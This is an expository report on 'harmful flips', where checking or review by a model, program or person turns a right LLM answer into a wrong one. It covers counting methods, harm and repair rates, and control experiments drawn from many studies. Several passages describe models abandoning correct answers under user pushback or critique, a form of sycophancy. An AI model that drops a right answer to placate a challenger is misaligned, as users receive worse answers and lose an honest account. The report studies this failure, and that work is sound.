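# When checking makes a right answer wrong: counting and pricing harmful flips

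## What is a harmful flip, and how does it differ from a missed error?

Large language models make mistakes, and a common remedy is to check their answers before anyone relies on them. The checker may be the same model, another model, an ordinary program or a person. Checking often catches a real mistake and improves the answer. But the checker can also find fault with a right answer, and the system may then replace it with a wrong one. This change from right to wrong is a harmful flip. Researchers have known about the problem since at least 2023, when Huang, Chen and colleagues tracked how answers change when models review their own reasoning, in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, and found that accuracy often fell.

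*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) gives an example of a harmful flip. In its set-up, one model solves a mathematics problem, a reviewer accepts or rejects the solution with a written critique but without seeing the reference answer, and the solver revises once after a rejection. On an olympiad problem about circles through points of a triangle, the solver (Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) correctly answered 17. The reviewer, which was the same model in a second role, rejected the answer. The solution had counted one circle for each of 17 sets of three points that don't lie on a line, and the reviewer objected that some of these circles must coincide. It cited the nine-point circle, which is real geometry but doesn't lower the count here. In response, the solver changed its answer to 7.

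A missed error, by contrast, is a wrong answer that the check lets through. In the same experiments, the weakest reviewer, Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B, smoothly restated a solution and approved its answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

Without the reviewer, the wrong answer of 6 would remain, because the solver had already made that mistake, but the answer to the circle problem would be the correct 17 instead of 7. The review created the mistake in the circle problem, whereas it only failed to catch the other one. A missed error can still do harm, since someone who knows that an answer passed review may trust it more than they should.

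### What counts as a checker

In this report, a checker is anything that examines a finished or partial answer and can cause it to change. The definition is broad because very different things can do this.

The easiest check to set up is a second pass by the same model. Huang and colleagues call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside feedback. The instruction may simply ask the model to review its answer, or it may be much stricter. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) have the model devise and run at least two checks on its answer, such as substituting the result back into the problem, and tell it to keep the answer if all the checks pass.

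An agent, a model that works by issuing commands on a computer, can also use evidence from outside itself in a second pass. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script to make a web service wait for its database. Before finishing, the agent tests the script on an address that includes a port number and gets an error message, because the script treats the address and port as the database's name. The agent rewrites that part and runs its checks again.

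The reviewer can also be a different model, such as one from another developer that Tanveer also tried, or a program with no language model in it. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a program that recomputes an agent's stated total from the figures the agent actually received. It needs only the record of the run, not the right answer. But if the agent never looked up one of the figures, the total can match the record and still be wrong, which is presumably why a companion check confirms that the agent made every call the task required.

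The checker may also be a person. In an exchange in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), ChatGPT gives the mean of some scores as 11, a student asks whether it isn't 12.167, and ChatGPT apologises and adopts the student's figure, which is correct. If 11 had been right and ChatGPT had still changed its answer, that would have been a harmful flip. *ReCrit* (2026), which deals with users who challenge a model's answer, makes the general point that changing an answer helps if the original was wrong and harms if it was right.

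### Four outcomes, and more than four routes

An answer scored before and after a check has four possible outcomes. A right answer can stay right, or it can become wrong, which is a harmful flip. A wrong answer can become right, which is a repair, or it can stay wrong. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sorts answers this way and also uses the term "harmful flip". Other work uses different terms for the same event. Tanveer calls it "damage", and *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) calls it a "false flip".

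This scoring requires a reference answer. The system has only the old answer, a verdict and perhaps a new answer, which are not enough to tell a harmful flip from a repair.

The four outcomes also leave out what happened in between, and that matters for anyone who wants to prevent the bad ones:

| Before the check | Checker's verdict | What the system ends up with | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | The same answer | Correct pass |
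| Right | Wrong | A right answer, old or new | False alarm without a flip |
| Right | Wrong | A wrong answer | False alarm, then harmful flip |
| Wrong | Right | The same wrong answer | Missed error |
| Wrong | Wrong | A right answer | Repair |
| Wrong | Wrong | A wrong answer, old or new | Failed repair |

Luo and colleagues keep a separate category for checks that crash, time out or otherwise give no usable verdict.

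### How a right answer becomes a wrong one

A harmful flip usually happens in three steps. The checker raises a false alarm by rejecting a right answer, the system acts on the alarm, and the answer it then produces is wrong. All three steps happened for the 17 circles, and if any one of them had not, the final answer would still have been right.

A false alarm, however confident, does not make a right answer wrong unless someone changes the answer in response. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a critic model checking another model's solution to a puzzle in which the solver must work out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. The critic derived the rule independently and predicted a ninth row identical to the one in the solution. It then misread a 6 in the solution as a 7 and declared the 7 an illegal colour. The solver quoted its row again, but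 the critic insisted. So a checker can work out the right answer itself and still reject it. The grid was still correct after the argument because the solver had not changed it.

The remaining step is deciding whether to act on the critique. In Tanveer's set-up, the solver can read the critique and still return its original answer, and some right answers survived a false rejection this way. Zhang describes a more formal safeguard for some runs, in which the second pass must declare KEEP or CHANGE and the system follows the declaration. If the declaration is KEEP, the original answer stands even if the model has written out a different one. An acceptance rule is a rule like this, which decides after the check whether the revised answer replaces the original.

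If the system acts on the objection, the solver works through the whole problem again. It may well arrive at 17 a second time, in which case there is no flip. When a problem has only one right answer, the solver can avoid a harmful flip only by returning to that answer. In programming tasks, more than one script can work, so an agent that rewrites a sound script because of a false alarm has wasted effort but may still finish with a sound script.

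(One consequence is that the last two links can be hard to tell apart from outside. When a solver returns the same number after a critique, it may have ignored the critique, or it may have redone the work and confirmed the number. Tanveer describes such cases as the solver ignoring the reviewer. That is a plausible reading, but the unchanged answer doesn't prove it.)

Harmful flips commonly start with a false alarm, but not always. *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials-science problems, traces most of its right-to-wrong changes to a fault that the model wrongly found in a correct answer. Dip and colleagues note that a model sometimes reinterprets the problem on a second pass, and so replaces a right answer with an answer to a different question. An answer may also change for reasons unrelated to checking. Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, treat any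 changed answer as a sign that the model rejected the old one, but they concede that this can't separate a deliberate revision from chance variation or a fresh calculation. A harmful flip is therefore defined only by the answers before and after. Where there was no false alarm, a more accurate verdict would not have prevented the flip, but an acceptance rule still might.

### Two ways to stay wrong

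A wrong answer passes through the same stages. If the checker approves it, the result is a missed error and the process stops. If the checker rejects it, the system still has to produce a better answer, which it may fail to do.

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) shows what it takes to repair a wrong answer. The problem asks how many ways the numbers 1 to 7 can be arranged so that no two neighbours have a product greater than 20. The model answered 28 because it had wrongly excluded arrangements that put 6 next to 1. A program then listed the valid arrangements and found 56. That was enough to reject the answer, but the model was also told that its count was incomplete. It then restored the missing arrangements to its argument and reached 56. With two other checking methods, the answer stayed at 28.

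Rejecting a wrong answer can be useless without a correct replacement. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a critic that examined a faulty solution to a problem about handshakes. The critic identified the step that human annotators had marked as the error, but its corrected answer was 22 handshakes, when the true number is 12. In a failed repair like this one, the checker correctly rejects an answer but replaces it with a wrong one.

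Missed errors and failed repairs both leave a wrong answer wrong, and Zhang's scheme counts both as persistent errors. Other researchers separate them. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) uses one prompt to ask for a verdict on a solution and another to ask for a correction, so a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Nilayam and colleagues call the missed error "inherit-propagate" and the failed repair "detect-miscorrect". The distinction matters because the remedies are very different. Missed errors call for a checker that detects more, but a more sensitive checker won't help the solver fix errors that are already being detected.

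Nilayam and colleagues also use "detect-miscorrect" for right answers that a revision makes wrong, because these were rare in their runs. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to study what models produce when they revise an answer, but it groups the one outcome that the check causes with one that it only fails to prevent.

### What a system can do with a rejection

So far, a rejection has mostly led to a revision, but a system can respond in other ways, and its response determines whether a false alarm can make a right answer wrong.

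A check can replace the original answer with a new one, written either by the checker or by the solver in response to the critique. In Tanveer's pipeline, for example, whatever the solver returns after a rejection is final. With this kind of check, a single false alarm is enough to start a flip.

The model can solve the problem again from scratch instead of editing its answer. In *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026), the model generates a new answer whenever the verifier judges the current one incorrect. If the verifier has the reference answers, it never sends a right answer back for a retry, so none can be lost. Huang and colleagues showed that some early successes of self-correction depended on this arrangement, in which the loop stopped as soon as the answer matched the known label. A fallible verifier removes this protection because it can reject right answers. Repeated retries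 can even make things worse if the verifier keeps making the same mistake. If the right answer is 17 and the verifier always judges 17 incorrect, it will reject every new 17, and the loop will stop only when the model gives a different number.

The system can also withhold the answer, by giving none or by passing the case to a person. The nearest example is data labelling. In *ACT as Human* (2025), a critic model looks for mistakes in labels that another model has assigned, and people have a limited budget for rechecking the suspicious ones. A false alarm uses some of that budget on a correct label. Where no person is available, the user goes without a right answer. In both cases, the false alarm alone doesn't replace a right answer with a wrong one. A flip would happen only if the person rechecking the label also made a mistake.

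The difference between a harmful flip and a missed error matters because reducing one can increase the other. A stricter checker misses fewer errors but may raise more false alarms. For example, a checker that rejected every answer would miss no errors, but it would put every right answer at risk in a system that replaces rejected answers.

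## How are flips counted, and why does accuracy hide them?

Whether a check does more good than harm depends on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong. Scoring every answer by the same rule before and after the check gives a two-by-two table. Zhang gives the counts below for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, which has 1,319 school-level arithmetic problems. The model answered each problem and then reviewed its own answer once, without outside help.

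| | Right after | Wrong after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong before | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |
| Total | 567 | 752 | 1,319 |

Accuracy depends only on the total number of right answers. The review raised that total from 230 to 567, which raised accuracy by 25.5 points, from 17.4% to 43.0%. But it also made 44 of the 230 originally right answers wrong, or 19.1% of them. The totals hide this because they would be the same if the review had flipped no right answers and made 337 repairs, or if it had flipped all 230 and made 567.

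### Choosing the denominator

The same 44 flips can produce very different percentages, depending on what they are divided by. Dividing them by the 230 answers that were right before the check gives the harm rate, *h*, which is 19.1%. Dividing them by all 1,319 answers gives the overall flip rate, which is only 3.3%. Dividing them by the 752 answers that ended up wrong gives the share of those errors that the check caused, which is 5.9%. For repairs, the usual figure is the repair rate, *r*, which is the 381 repairs divided by the 1,089 answers that were wrong before the check, or 35.0%.

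The choice of denominator can even reverse a comparison. Zhang also reports on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, which answered 3,270 yes/no questions about short passages from a test called BoolQ. It got 2,921 right at first, and its review flipped 159 of those. Its harm rate is 5.4%, less than a third of the smaller model's. But its overall flip rate is 4.9%, higher than the smaller model's 3.3%, because it had far more right answers to lose.

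The harm rate *h* describes what a check does to a right answer, so it is better for comparing checkers. The overall flip rate, which equals the starting accuracy *a* times *h*, is better for estimating how many flips will occur in a day's work. Papers use either rate, and sometimes both. Zhang's tables use the harm rate, but a chart comparing prompts in the same paper plots flips as a share of all answers.

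### When a check lowers accuracy

Suppose that a share *a* of the answers is right before the check. The check turns a share *h* of those wrong, which costs *ah* of all answers. The other answers, a share of 1 − *a*, start out wrong, and the check repairs a share *r* of them. Accuracy therefore changes by

(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*

For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, which again gives the gain of 25.5 points. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same relation in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, using the share of right answers that stay right (1 − *h*) in place of the harm rate. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any set of answers scored this way.

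Setting the change to zero and solving for *a* gives the break-even starting accuracy:

*a* = *r* / (*r* + *h*)

The check raises accuracy if the model starts below the break-even point and lowers it if the model starts above. This comparison treats a flip and a repair as equally important, which they often aren't. With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, the break-even point is 0.350 / 0.541, or about 65%. A model with the same two rates that started at 80% would fall to about 72%.

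This happened to Llama-3.1-70B, though with different rates. Its review repaired 122 of 349 wrong answers, or 35.0%, the same rate as the smaller model's. Its harm rate was much lower, so its break-even point was higher, at about 87%, but the model had started at 89.3%. The review made 159 harmful flips and 122 repairs, and accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Review lowered accuracy for this model and not the smaller one because this model had made so few mistakes to repair.

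*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) states that a check raises accuracy only if its repair rate exceeds its harm rate multiplied by *a* / (1 − *a*), where *a* is the share of answers that start out right. This multiplier is 3 when 75% of answers start out right and 19 when 95% do. At 95%, a check that flips more than one right answer in 19 lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error. A check that helped an older model can therefore harm its more accurate successor, even if neither rate has changed.

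A low harm rate can matter more than a high repair rate. Yang and colleagues asked eleven models of the time to answer questions a second time. On GSM8K, GPT-4 Turbo repaired 23.9% of its wrong answers, while Qwen-Max, a model from Alibaba, repaired 11.5%. Yet GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1% and Qwen-Max's rose from 96.1% to 96.4%, because GPT-4 Turbo flipped 3.2% of its right answers to wrong ones and Qwen-Max flipped about 0.1%.

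The 65% break-even point for Llama-3.1-8B rests on only 230 right answers, and Zhang's 95% interval for the harm rate runs from 14.2% to 24.3%. If the repair rate stays at 35%, the break-even point could be anywhere from 59% to 71%. A bigger doubt is whether a model that started at 65% would have these rates. In Yang and colleagues' tests on GSM8K, the slightly older Llama3-8B started at 71.0%, above the 65% break-even point, and still gained seven points, with a harm rate of 8.3% and a repair rate of 44.9%. The 65% follows from the two rates Zhang measured, and it isn't a forecast for other models or other ways of running the test.

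The rates also depend on the mix of tasks. Reitich had one model solve arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's solution, and used the rates from some problems to predict accuracy on others. When the new problems had the same mix of simple and deeply nested sums, a single pair of rates predicted accuracy with an average error of about 0.8 points. When all the new problems were of one nesting depth, the average error was 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each depth reduced that error to 3.8 points.

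Accuracy can also rise overall while the check does harm on one group of tasks. In another of Reitich's tests, a model chose between two candidate answers to each GSM8K problem, and accuracy rose from 71.8% to 74.0%. On the 134 problems with six or more sentences, it fell from 53.7% to 51.5%. The drop is only three answers, and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six ways of grouping the problems, so the result is little evidence about long problems, but it is a reason to look at groups separately.

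### What can be recovered from old results

Many published results give only the accuracy before and after a check. Reitich shows how much can be inferred from these two figures, using a result from the 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. GPT-4 had 191 of 200 GSM8K answers right before it reviewed them and 183 afterwards, so there were eight more flips than repairs. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so there were at most nine repairs and between eight and 17 flips. The harm rate was therefore between 4.2% and 8.9%, but the repair rate could have been anything from 0% to 100%.

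If we know how a check worked, we can sometimes work out the number of flips from the change in accuracy. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which the reference answers prevented any revision of a right answer. The number of right answers rose from 191 to 195, so the check must have made exactly four repairs.

These bounds are narrow for flips because GPT-4 made so few mistakes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the totals are consistent with any harm rate. A change in accuracy close to zero doesn't show how many flips occurred either. Zhang checked the individual records of two models on GSM8K and found that OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers both before and after its review, with no flips and no repairs. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, but its paired records contain 31 flips and 27 repairs that the totals don't reveal. Chance may account for some of those changes, because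 Phi-4-reasoning-plus generated its answers with some randomness.

### Splitting the rates into stages

The harm rate covers everything that can go wrong with a right answer, and so it doesn't show what needs fixing. For flips that begin with a false alarm, it is the product of three shares:

- the share of right answers that the checker rejects (the false-alarm rate)
- the share of those rejections on which the system acts
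- the share of those actions that end in a wrong answer

Suppose the checker rejects 20% of right answers, the system acts on 75% of these rejections, and 40% of the resulting answers are wrong. The harm rate is 0.20 × 0.75 × 0.40, or 6%. Halving any one of these three rates would halve the harm rate. Flips that happen without a false alarm need a separate count.

The repair rate is also a product of two numbers, the share of wrong answers that the checker catches and the share of those that end up right. So a repair rate of 35% could come from a checker that catches 35% of errors and a solver that fixes all of those, or from a checker that catches every error and a solver that fixes only 35% of them.

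Zhang's figures for Llama-3.1-8B allow a partial breakdown of the 708 answers that stayed wrong. In this run, the model declared KEEP 568 times and CHANGE 731 times, and in 20 further cases it failed to make a valid change. The kept answers were either right answers or missed errors, and at most 186 were right, because only 186 right answers survived the review. At least 382 of the 708 were therefore missed errors, and at most 326 were failed repairs. This assumes that the declarations and the table come from the same run, as the matching accuracy figures suggest. The model's main weakness was therefore failing to notice errors, though failed repairs may have been common too.

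We can learn much less about false alarms from the same totals. Each of the 44 flips required the model to reject a right answer, so there were at least 44 false alarms. But the model might also have rejected some or all of the other 186 right answers and then reached the right answer again. The totals don't show which declaration went with which answer, so the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 19% to 100%.

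To estimate every stage, a log needs the following for each question:

| What to record | What it makes it possible to estimate |
|---|---|
| First answer and the checker's verdict | False alarms and missed errors |
| Whether the system acted on the verdict | How many alarms it ignored |
| Any new answer, even one that the system discards | How often a revision is wrong |
| Final answer | Harm rate, repair rate and failed repairs |

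All the answers also need a score against the same reference. Without the discarded answers, a harm rate of zero could mean either that the checker raised no false alarms or that the acceptance rule blocked every bad revision.

Some systems have an extra stage that the log should record separately. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026), a model writes its reasoning as separate steps, judges the result, and then looks for the first faulty step. If it finds one, the system regenerates everything from that step on. If the model judges the answer wrong but can't find a faulty step, the system keeps the answer. Some false alarms would end there harmlessly, but we can count them only if the log records these cases.

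Researchers can also measure one part of the process in isolation. Samanta and colleagues do this for repairs by using the reference answer to choose which solutions the model should revise, which rules out false alarms and missed errors. Reitich does it for flips by starting with right answers only. Llama 3.2 revised 357 of its own Python programs that had already passed their tests, and 28 of them then failed, a harm rate of 7.8%. When the model also received material from a second model as help, 100 failed, or 28%. The programs, the tests and the revising model were the same in both runs, so a harm rate depends on the whole setup, not just the model. An experiment like this can't show whether the extra material would have led to enough repairs to make up for the added harm.

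### Why most alarms are false when errors are rare

Even a checker with a modest false-alarm rate can raise mostly false alarms, because there are often far more right answers than wrong ones. Flagging a small share of the right answers can then produce more alarms than flagging nearly all of the wrong ones.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested programs and models that look for invented or inaccurate references in scientific papers. One of the better checkers, Claude Opus 4.7, flagged 90.6% of the bad references and 15.4% of the good ones. About 54% of the references in the main test set were bad, so about 87% of its flags were correct. Bad references are much rarer in real submissions, and Kim and colleagues take 2% as a realistic figure. At that rate, 1,000 references would include 20 bad ones. If the checker still flagged the same shares of good and bad references, it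 would flag about 18 of the 20 bad ones and about 151 of the 980 good ones, so almost nine in ten of its flags would be wrong.

The same calculation for three of the models in the study looks like this:

| Checker | Bad references flagged (of 20) | Good references flagged (of 980) | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | About 10 | 49 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | About 18 | 151 | 89% |
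| DeepSeek-V3.2 | About 18 | 688 | 97% |

In general, if *f* is the false-alarm rate and *d* is the share of wrong answers that the checker catches, the share of alarms that are false is

*af* / (*af* + (1 − *a*)*d*)

When *a* is close to 1, better detection hardly changes the result. If Claude Opus 4.7 caught every bad reference, 88% of its alarms would still be false. Halving its false-alarm rate would reduce the share of false alarms more, to about 81%. The result also depends on the assumption that 2% of references are bad, but even at 5%, about three-quarters of the alarms would be false.

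The checkers in this study only flag references, and Kim and colleagues insist that a person must review every flag, so there is no second answer to use in calculating a harm rate. But suppose a program rewrote every reference that Claude Opus 4.7 flagged and repaired all 18 bad ones. It would still do more harm than good if it spoiled more than 12% of the 151 good references it rewrote.

### Checking the same answers repeatedly

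If one check raises accuracy, it is tempting to run it again. The accuracy formula also gives the result of repeated checks, provided that the two rates stay the same in every round. If *a* is the accuracy before a round, the accuracy after it is

*a*(1 − *h*) + (1 − *a*)*r*

Accuracy stops changing when flips and repairs are equal in number, which happens at the break-even point, *r* / (*r* + *h*). Each round multiplies the distance from that point by 1 − *h* − *r*. If this factor is between 0 and 1, accuracy moves closer to the break-even point each round and never crosses it, wherever it starts.

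With Llama-3.1-8B's rates, the factor is 0.46 and the limit is about 65%. The table shows the accuracy these rates would produce from the model's actual starting accuracy and from a hypothetical 90%. Zhang measured only the first round in the first column, and the other values are calculated from the rates.

| Rounds of checking | Start at 17.4% | Start at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43.0% | 76.3% |
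| 2 | 54.7% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 60.1% | 67.1% |
| 4 | 62.6% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 63.7% | 65.2% |

At the limit, every further round would turn about 12% of all answers from right to wrong and the same number from wrong to right, so accuracy would stay the same. Someone watching only the accuracy would conclude that the extra rounds did nothing.

A check avoids this limit only if it never flips a right answer. If *h* is zero and the repair rate is above zero, accuracy tends to 100%.

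Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested whether real models behave this way in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*. They measured the starting accuracy and the two rates in a single round, used them to predict a curve, and compared it with the accuracy of models that answered the same questions again for five rounds. They used eight models and eight sets of questions, but ran only some of the 64 combinations because of the cost. In their graphs, accuracy approaches the predicted limit without exceeding it. The predicted and measured curves look close, but the paper gives no figure for the size of the errors.

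Two further results support the theory more directly. The researchers gave Llama3-8B sets of answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and accuracy converged to the same value each time. They also reproduced a decline by prompting the model with "Are you sure?" on GSM8K, where its accuracy started above the limit for that prompt and fell towards it. The decline is hard to explain if each round simply gives the model more time to find its mistakes.

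The assumption of constant rates has weaker support. The paper shows that the rates stayed nearly constant over the rounds for Llama3-8B, but not for the other models. In these experiments the model saw only its latest answer in each round, so its chance of repairing a given question should have stayed the same. But there is still reason to expect the overall rates to drift, because the mix of questions still wrong can change. Suppose a model has 100 wrong answers, and in each round it has an 80% chance of repairing each of 50 of them and no chance of repairing the rest. The first round repairs about 40. Only ten of the remaining 60 are repairable, so the next round repairs about eight, and the repair rate drops from 40% to 13%.

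Something like this may explain a result in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept correcting more of their errors through three rounds, reaching 68% and 61%, but DeepSeek levelled off at 20% after the first. With constant rates, a curve can only go flat after one round if *r* and *h* add up to 1, so DeepSeek would have to flip 80% of its right answers in every round. It is much more likely that the first round fixed the easy errors and the model couldn't fix the rest. For a model like this, a prediction from the first round would overestimate the gains from later rounds.

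Reitich also tested whether the same arithmetic can predict accuracy after two different checks in a row, applying each check's rates in turn. Mistral, a small open model, answered a problem again after seeing a solution by Llama 3.2, and Qwen 2.5 then reviewed Mistral's new answer and replaced it if it seemed wrong. Predictions of the final accuracy based on rates averaged over all the problems were 12 points too high for pairs of linear equations and 11 points too high for the most deeply nested sums. Using separate rates for each type of problem cut the first error to less than two points, but the second only to about six.

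## What can make a measured flip rate wrong?

A model may change its answer when asked the same question again, even if nobody has criticised the first answer, so some of the flips would have happened without a checker. However, the calculations so far attribute every flip to the check.

A model's answers can flip by chance, and these flips can look like a reviewer's effect even if the model ignored the critique. If a model has a probability *p* of solving each question and answers each one twice, independently, the share of answers that go from right to wrong is *p*(1 − *p*), and the same share go from wrong to right. At *p* = 0.8, each share is 16%. Accuracy stays at 80%, but the harm rate is 20% (16 out of 80) and the repair rate is 80% (16 out of 20).

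Real chance flips are usually rarer than this, because some questions are much harder than others. A model that always solves 80% of the questions and never solves the rest also has an accuracy of 80%, but none of its answers flip. The expected share of chance flips is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over the questions, which *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the prediction variance. This average and the variance from differences in difficulty add up to *a*(1 − *a*), where *a* is the accuracy. At 80% accuracy, chance flips could therefore be from 0% to 16% of all answers, and only repeated answers to the same questions can show where a model falls in that range.

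Some errors persist when a question is answered again. *Verification Mirage* (2026) took 1,503 wrong answers to questions about medical images and had the questions answered again with the first answer hidden. Only 125 of the new answers (8.3%) were right. If every question had been equally hard, the new answers would have been right as often as answers to the whole set, presumably far more than 8% of the time.

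Turning off the randomness in a model's output doesn't reliably eliminate chance flips. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond three times, with identical prompts. They set the temperature to 0, at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Answers to the same question still differed in 22.4% of pairs.

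### Separating the checker from chance

The usual control is a plain re-solve, in which the model answers again without any critique. Researchers can hide the first answer or leave it in the conversation. The choice matters because models tend to stick to an answer they can see.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, measured this with moral questions on which a model's verdict varies. They replayed conversations with and without one line of user pushback, keeping everything else identical. Models sometimes changed their verdict even without the pushback. But when the conversation contained the verdict a model gave less often, the model switched away from it only about half as often as independent answers would predict. When the conversation also contained written reasons for that verdict, the model switched about 40% as often as predicted. So *p*(1 − *p*) overstates the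 chance flips in a system where the model's first answer stays in its context. The fair control for such a system keeps that answer and removes only the critique.

The wording of the request matters too. Starting from a fixed first answer on GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when Hao and colleagues simply told it to answer again, and 16.7% when they told it to reconsider. Roughly half of the changes after "reconsider" would therefore be expected from a neutral request. (These figures include changes from one wrong answer to another, so they aren't harm rates.)

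Hao and colleagues also ran a larger test of debate between models. Five copies of GPT-4o answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions, then answered again on 1,040 questions where they had disagreed. In the control, each copy reconsidered without seeing the others' answers. The copies still changed 1,923 of their 5,200 answers (37%), including 452 harmful flips and 727 repairs. When they saw one another's answers, they changed 2,436. Of those, 1,342 had also changed in the control, though not always to the same new answer. Without the control, a reader might have attributed all 2,436 changes to the other copies' influence. The 37% is probably much higher than the rate on ordinary questions, because the test used questions on which the copies had already disagreed.

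Repairs need a similar control. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, let small coding models retry programs that had failed their tests. The smallest Qwen model solved 56.6% of the tasks at first and 68.8% after up to eight retries in which it saw its failed program and the test results. When it instead started each retry from the original request alone, it reached 74.9%. The extra attempts therefore explain the 12.2-point gain, and seeing the failed program seems to have held the model back. Verma had to add randomness to the retries, because otherwise the control would have produced the same program every time. Only failed programs got a retry, so this experiment can't measure harmful flips.

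The control should use the model that writes the final answer. *Revision or Re-Solving?* (2026) describes a case in which a weak model was right, but a stronger model meant to review its answer solved the question from scratch and got it wrong. The control there should be the stronger model working alone. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), several comparisons between a panel of models and a single model changed sign when a different single model was the reference.

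It also helps to start every version of the experiment from the same first answers, as Zhang did when comparing five review instructions on BoolQ. Otherwise, some of the difference in flips could come from different answers being right at the start. Repeating the second pass from those shared answers shows how often each answer flips with and without a critique. If a right answer flips in nine runs out of ten with the critique and one in ten without it, that is good evidence against the critique. If it flips in two runs out of ten either way, the critique probably made no difference.

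A comparison with the control shows what the critique adds, but not whether to run a second pass at all. Suppose 20% of right answers flip in a plain re-solve and 12% flip after a critique. The critique makes the second pass safer, but the system still loses 12% of the right answers it would have kept without a second pass.

### When the record is wrong

A flip rate also depends on which text the researchers count as the answer, as Zhang's records for three models on GSM8K show.

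OLMo-3-7B had no flips in its 1,319 pairs of answers, but it explicitly decided to KEEP its answer in only 869 of them. In another 432, the system applied KEEP by default, presumably because the output contained no usable decision. A third of the apparent stability therefore comes from a software rule. The zero flip rate is correct for the system as a whole, but it is much weaker evidence that the model can recognise a right answer.

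Phi-4-reasoning-plus often reached its limit of 1,024 reasoning tokens (short pieces of text), doing so in 650 first attempts and 546 revisions. A short follow-up prompt then drew a final answer from the unfinished reasoning. The 31 flips and 27 repairs are changes between answers obtained this way, and the model might have behaved quite differently if it had finished reasoning.

The strangest result is for Qwen2.5-32B. Its accuracy after the review was 37.1% or 0.0%, depending on which answer Zhang scored:

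| Model | Accuracy before | After, following the KEEP/CHANGE rule | After, scoring the answer extracted from the review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 43.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 37.9% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 47.5% | 48.6% | 26.8% |

The 0.0% is much more likely to reflect the format of Qwen's output than a sudden inability to do arithmetic. Taken literally, it would mean that the review made every right answer wrong, but 664 of Qwen's 1,319 reviews were failed attempts at a change, and the rule kept the original answer where it could.

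Truncation can also make a check seem good at correcting mistakes when it mostly finishes incomplete work. In Dip and colleagues' test on GSM8K, checking every answer left accuracy unchanged at 93.4%. The token limit had cut short only 38 first attempts, and on these the check raised accuracy from 15.8% to 52.6%, a gain of 14 right answers. On the 1,281 complete attempts, it lowered accuracy from 95.7% to 94.6%, a loss of about 14. The overall accuracy doesn't show this net harm to complete answers because the check also gave the incomplete ones more room to finish. A longer limit on the first attempt raised accuracy to 94.5% with no second call.

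Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, separate such effects from real changes of answer. They split the change in accuracy into three parts:

- the net gain among questions where a program could read both answers
- the gain from right answers that became readable only on the second pass
- the loss from right answers followed by an unreadable one

The three add up exactly to the total. In the 12 combinations of model and task with a substantial share of unreadable answers, the two formatting effects together generally outweighed the changes among readable answers. Prompt wording could even reverse the apparent result. Reviewing seemed to do harm when the prompts often made the review run out of room. After the researchers fixed this, most of the remaining unreadable answers came from the first pass, and reviewing seemed to help.

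Chen and colleagues also took reasoning that the models had already written and forced the models to finish it with a readable answer. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the apparent effect and the effect among readable answers, which is fairly strong evidence that much of the apparent self-correction was due to formatting. But not all flips were artefacts. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion parameters, often changed readable answers, and frequently for the worse.

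When the scoring program can't read some second answers, it is safer to report the harm rate as a range. Suppose 800 first answers are right, and on the second answer 16 of them clearly become wrong and 24 become unreadable. The harm rate is 2% if all 24 unreadable answers are actually right and 5% if all are wrong. If users would receive the unreadable text, the higher rate is the relevant one for them.

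Yes-or-no questions can also distort the flip rate, because models under pressure can drift towards "no" however the question is phrased. Huang and Zhang found this by asking for the same judgement in opposite ways, such as whether an action was wrong and whether it was acceptable. A consistent model says "yes" to exactly one of these. On arithmetic questions, a fairly confident opposing opinion lowered the combined rate of "yes" answers to the two phrasings by 13.5 points. A test with only one phrasing would pick up about half of that shift, and would count too many flips where the first answer was "yes" and too few where it was "no".

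### When the reference answer is wrong

Mistakes in the reference answers make the flip rate wrong even when the record is perfect. If a model's first answer matches a mistaken reference and the checker corrects the answer, the scoring counts a harmful flip. It counts a repair when a right answer changes to match the mistaken reference.

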